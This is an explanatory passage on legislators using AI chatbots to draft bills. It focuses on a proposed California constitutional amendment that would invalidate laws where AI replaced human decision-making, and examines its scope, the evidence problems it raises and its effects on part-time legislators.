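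Some legislators have disclosed their AI use without being required to. New York Assemblymember Clyde Vanel said in 2023 that he had used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Legislators will be less willing to disclose AI use if opponents can use the admission to attack the bill, or to overturn it after it becomes law.

### California's proposed amendment

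On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who also wrote AB 316, announced a proposed amendment to the part of the state constitution that governs the legislature. It would invalidate a law if AI replaced human decision-making in creating it. Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment* (2026) describes the measure in one place as introduced and in another as something Krell plans to introduce. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. To take effect, the amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber and then a majority of the state's voters.

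Krell says the aim is to "preserve the primacy of human decision making". Voters can't remove a chatbot that makes a bad choice about dams, as they could a legislator. A constitutional rule would also be harder to get around than the House's policy on AI, because a majority couldn't waive it for a convenient bill. And the threat of losing a whole law would give legislators a strong reason to keep people in charge of drafting.

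The amendment's reach depends on what counts as AI replacing human decision-making. Legislators vote on every bill, so on a narrow reading AI never replaces their decision and the amendment would change almost nothing. On a broad reading, a law could be invalid because a chatbot picked one definition and nobody reconsidered it. Focal News at one point describes the measure as invalidating any law drafted by a machine, which goes further than Krell's description. Law professor Ryan Calo said such a law needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom".

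In 2024, Arizona Representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes, and the bill became law. Kolodin chose the policy and other legislators voted for it, but ChatGPT helped with the words that determine what the law covers. Under a rule like Krell's, a court would have to decide whether that was help or replacement.

Krell did not specify how anyone would determine AI's role in a law. The finished text is poor evidence, since people edit chatbot drafts and chatbots imitate human writing. A court would probably want the sponsor's drafts and chatbot conversations, which legislators expect to keep confidential. US courts also often refuse to examine a properly signed bill for faults in how the legislature passed it, so the amendment would need to specify when they should. Legislators who feared a lawsuit might delete their records instead of avoiding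 AI.

The penalty can also protect the status quo. Suppose the dam bill passes and raises inspections from two to five, and an owner facing a fine proves that a chatbot made the key choices. The court strikes down the law, and the number goes back to two. The owner has blocked the change just as a hostile committee chair would have, and a proposal for state inspectors is no closer to a vote. A legislature could avoid this by checking for human review before the final vote, when members can still correct a bill without losing it.

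A ban would also burden some legislators more than others. California's legislators work full time and have staff, but Senator Amber Hulse of South Dakota, who has no full-time aides, uses AI to write legislation. If her state copied the amendment, Hulse could rely more on the state's drafting office or write more of each bill herself. She could also introduce a lobbyist's model bill, and might not know whether the lobbyist had written it with AI.
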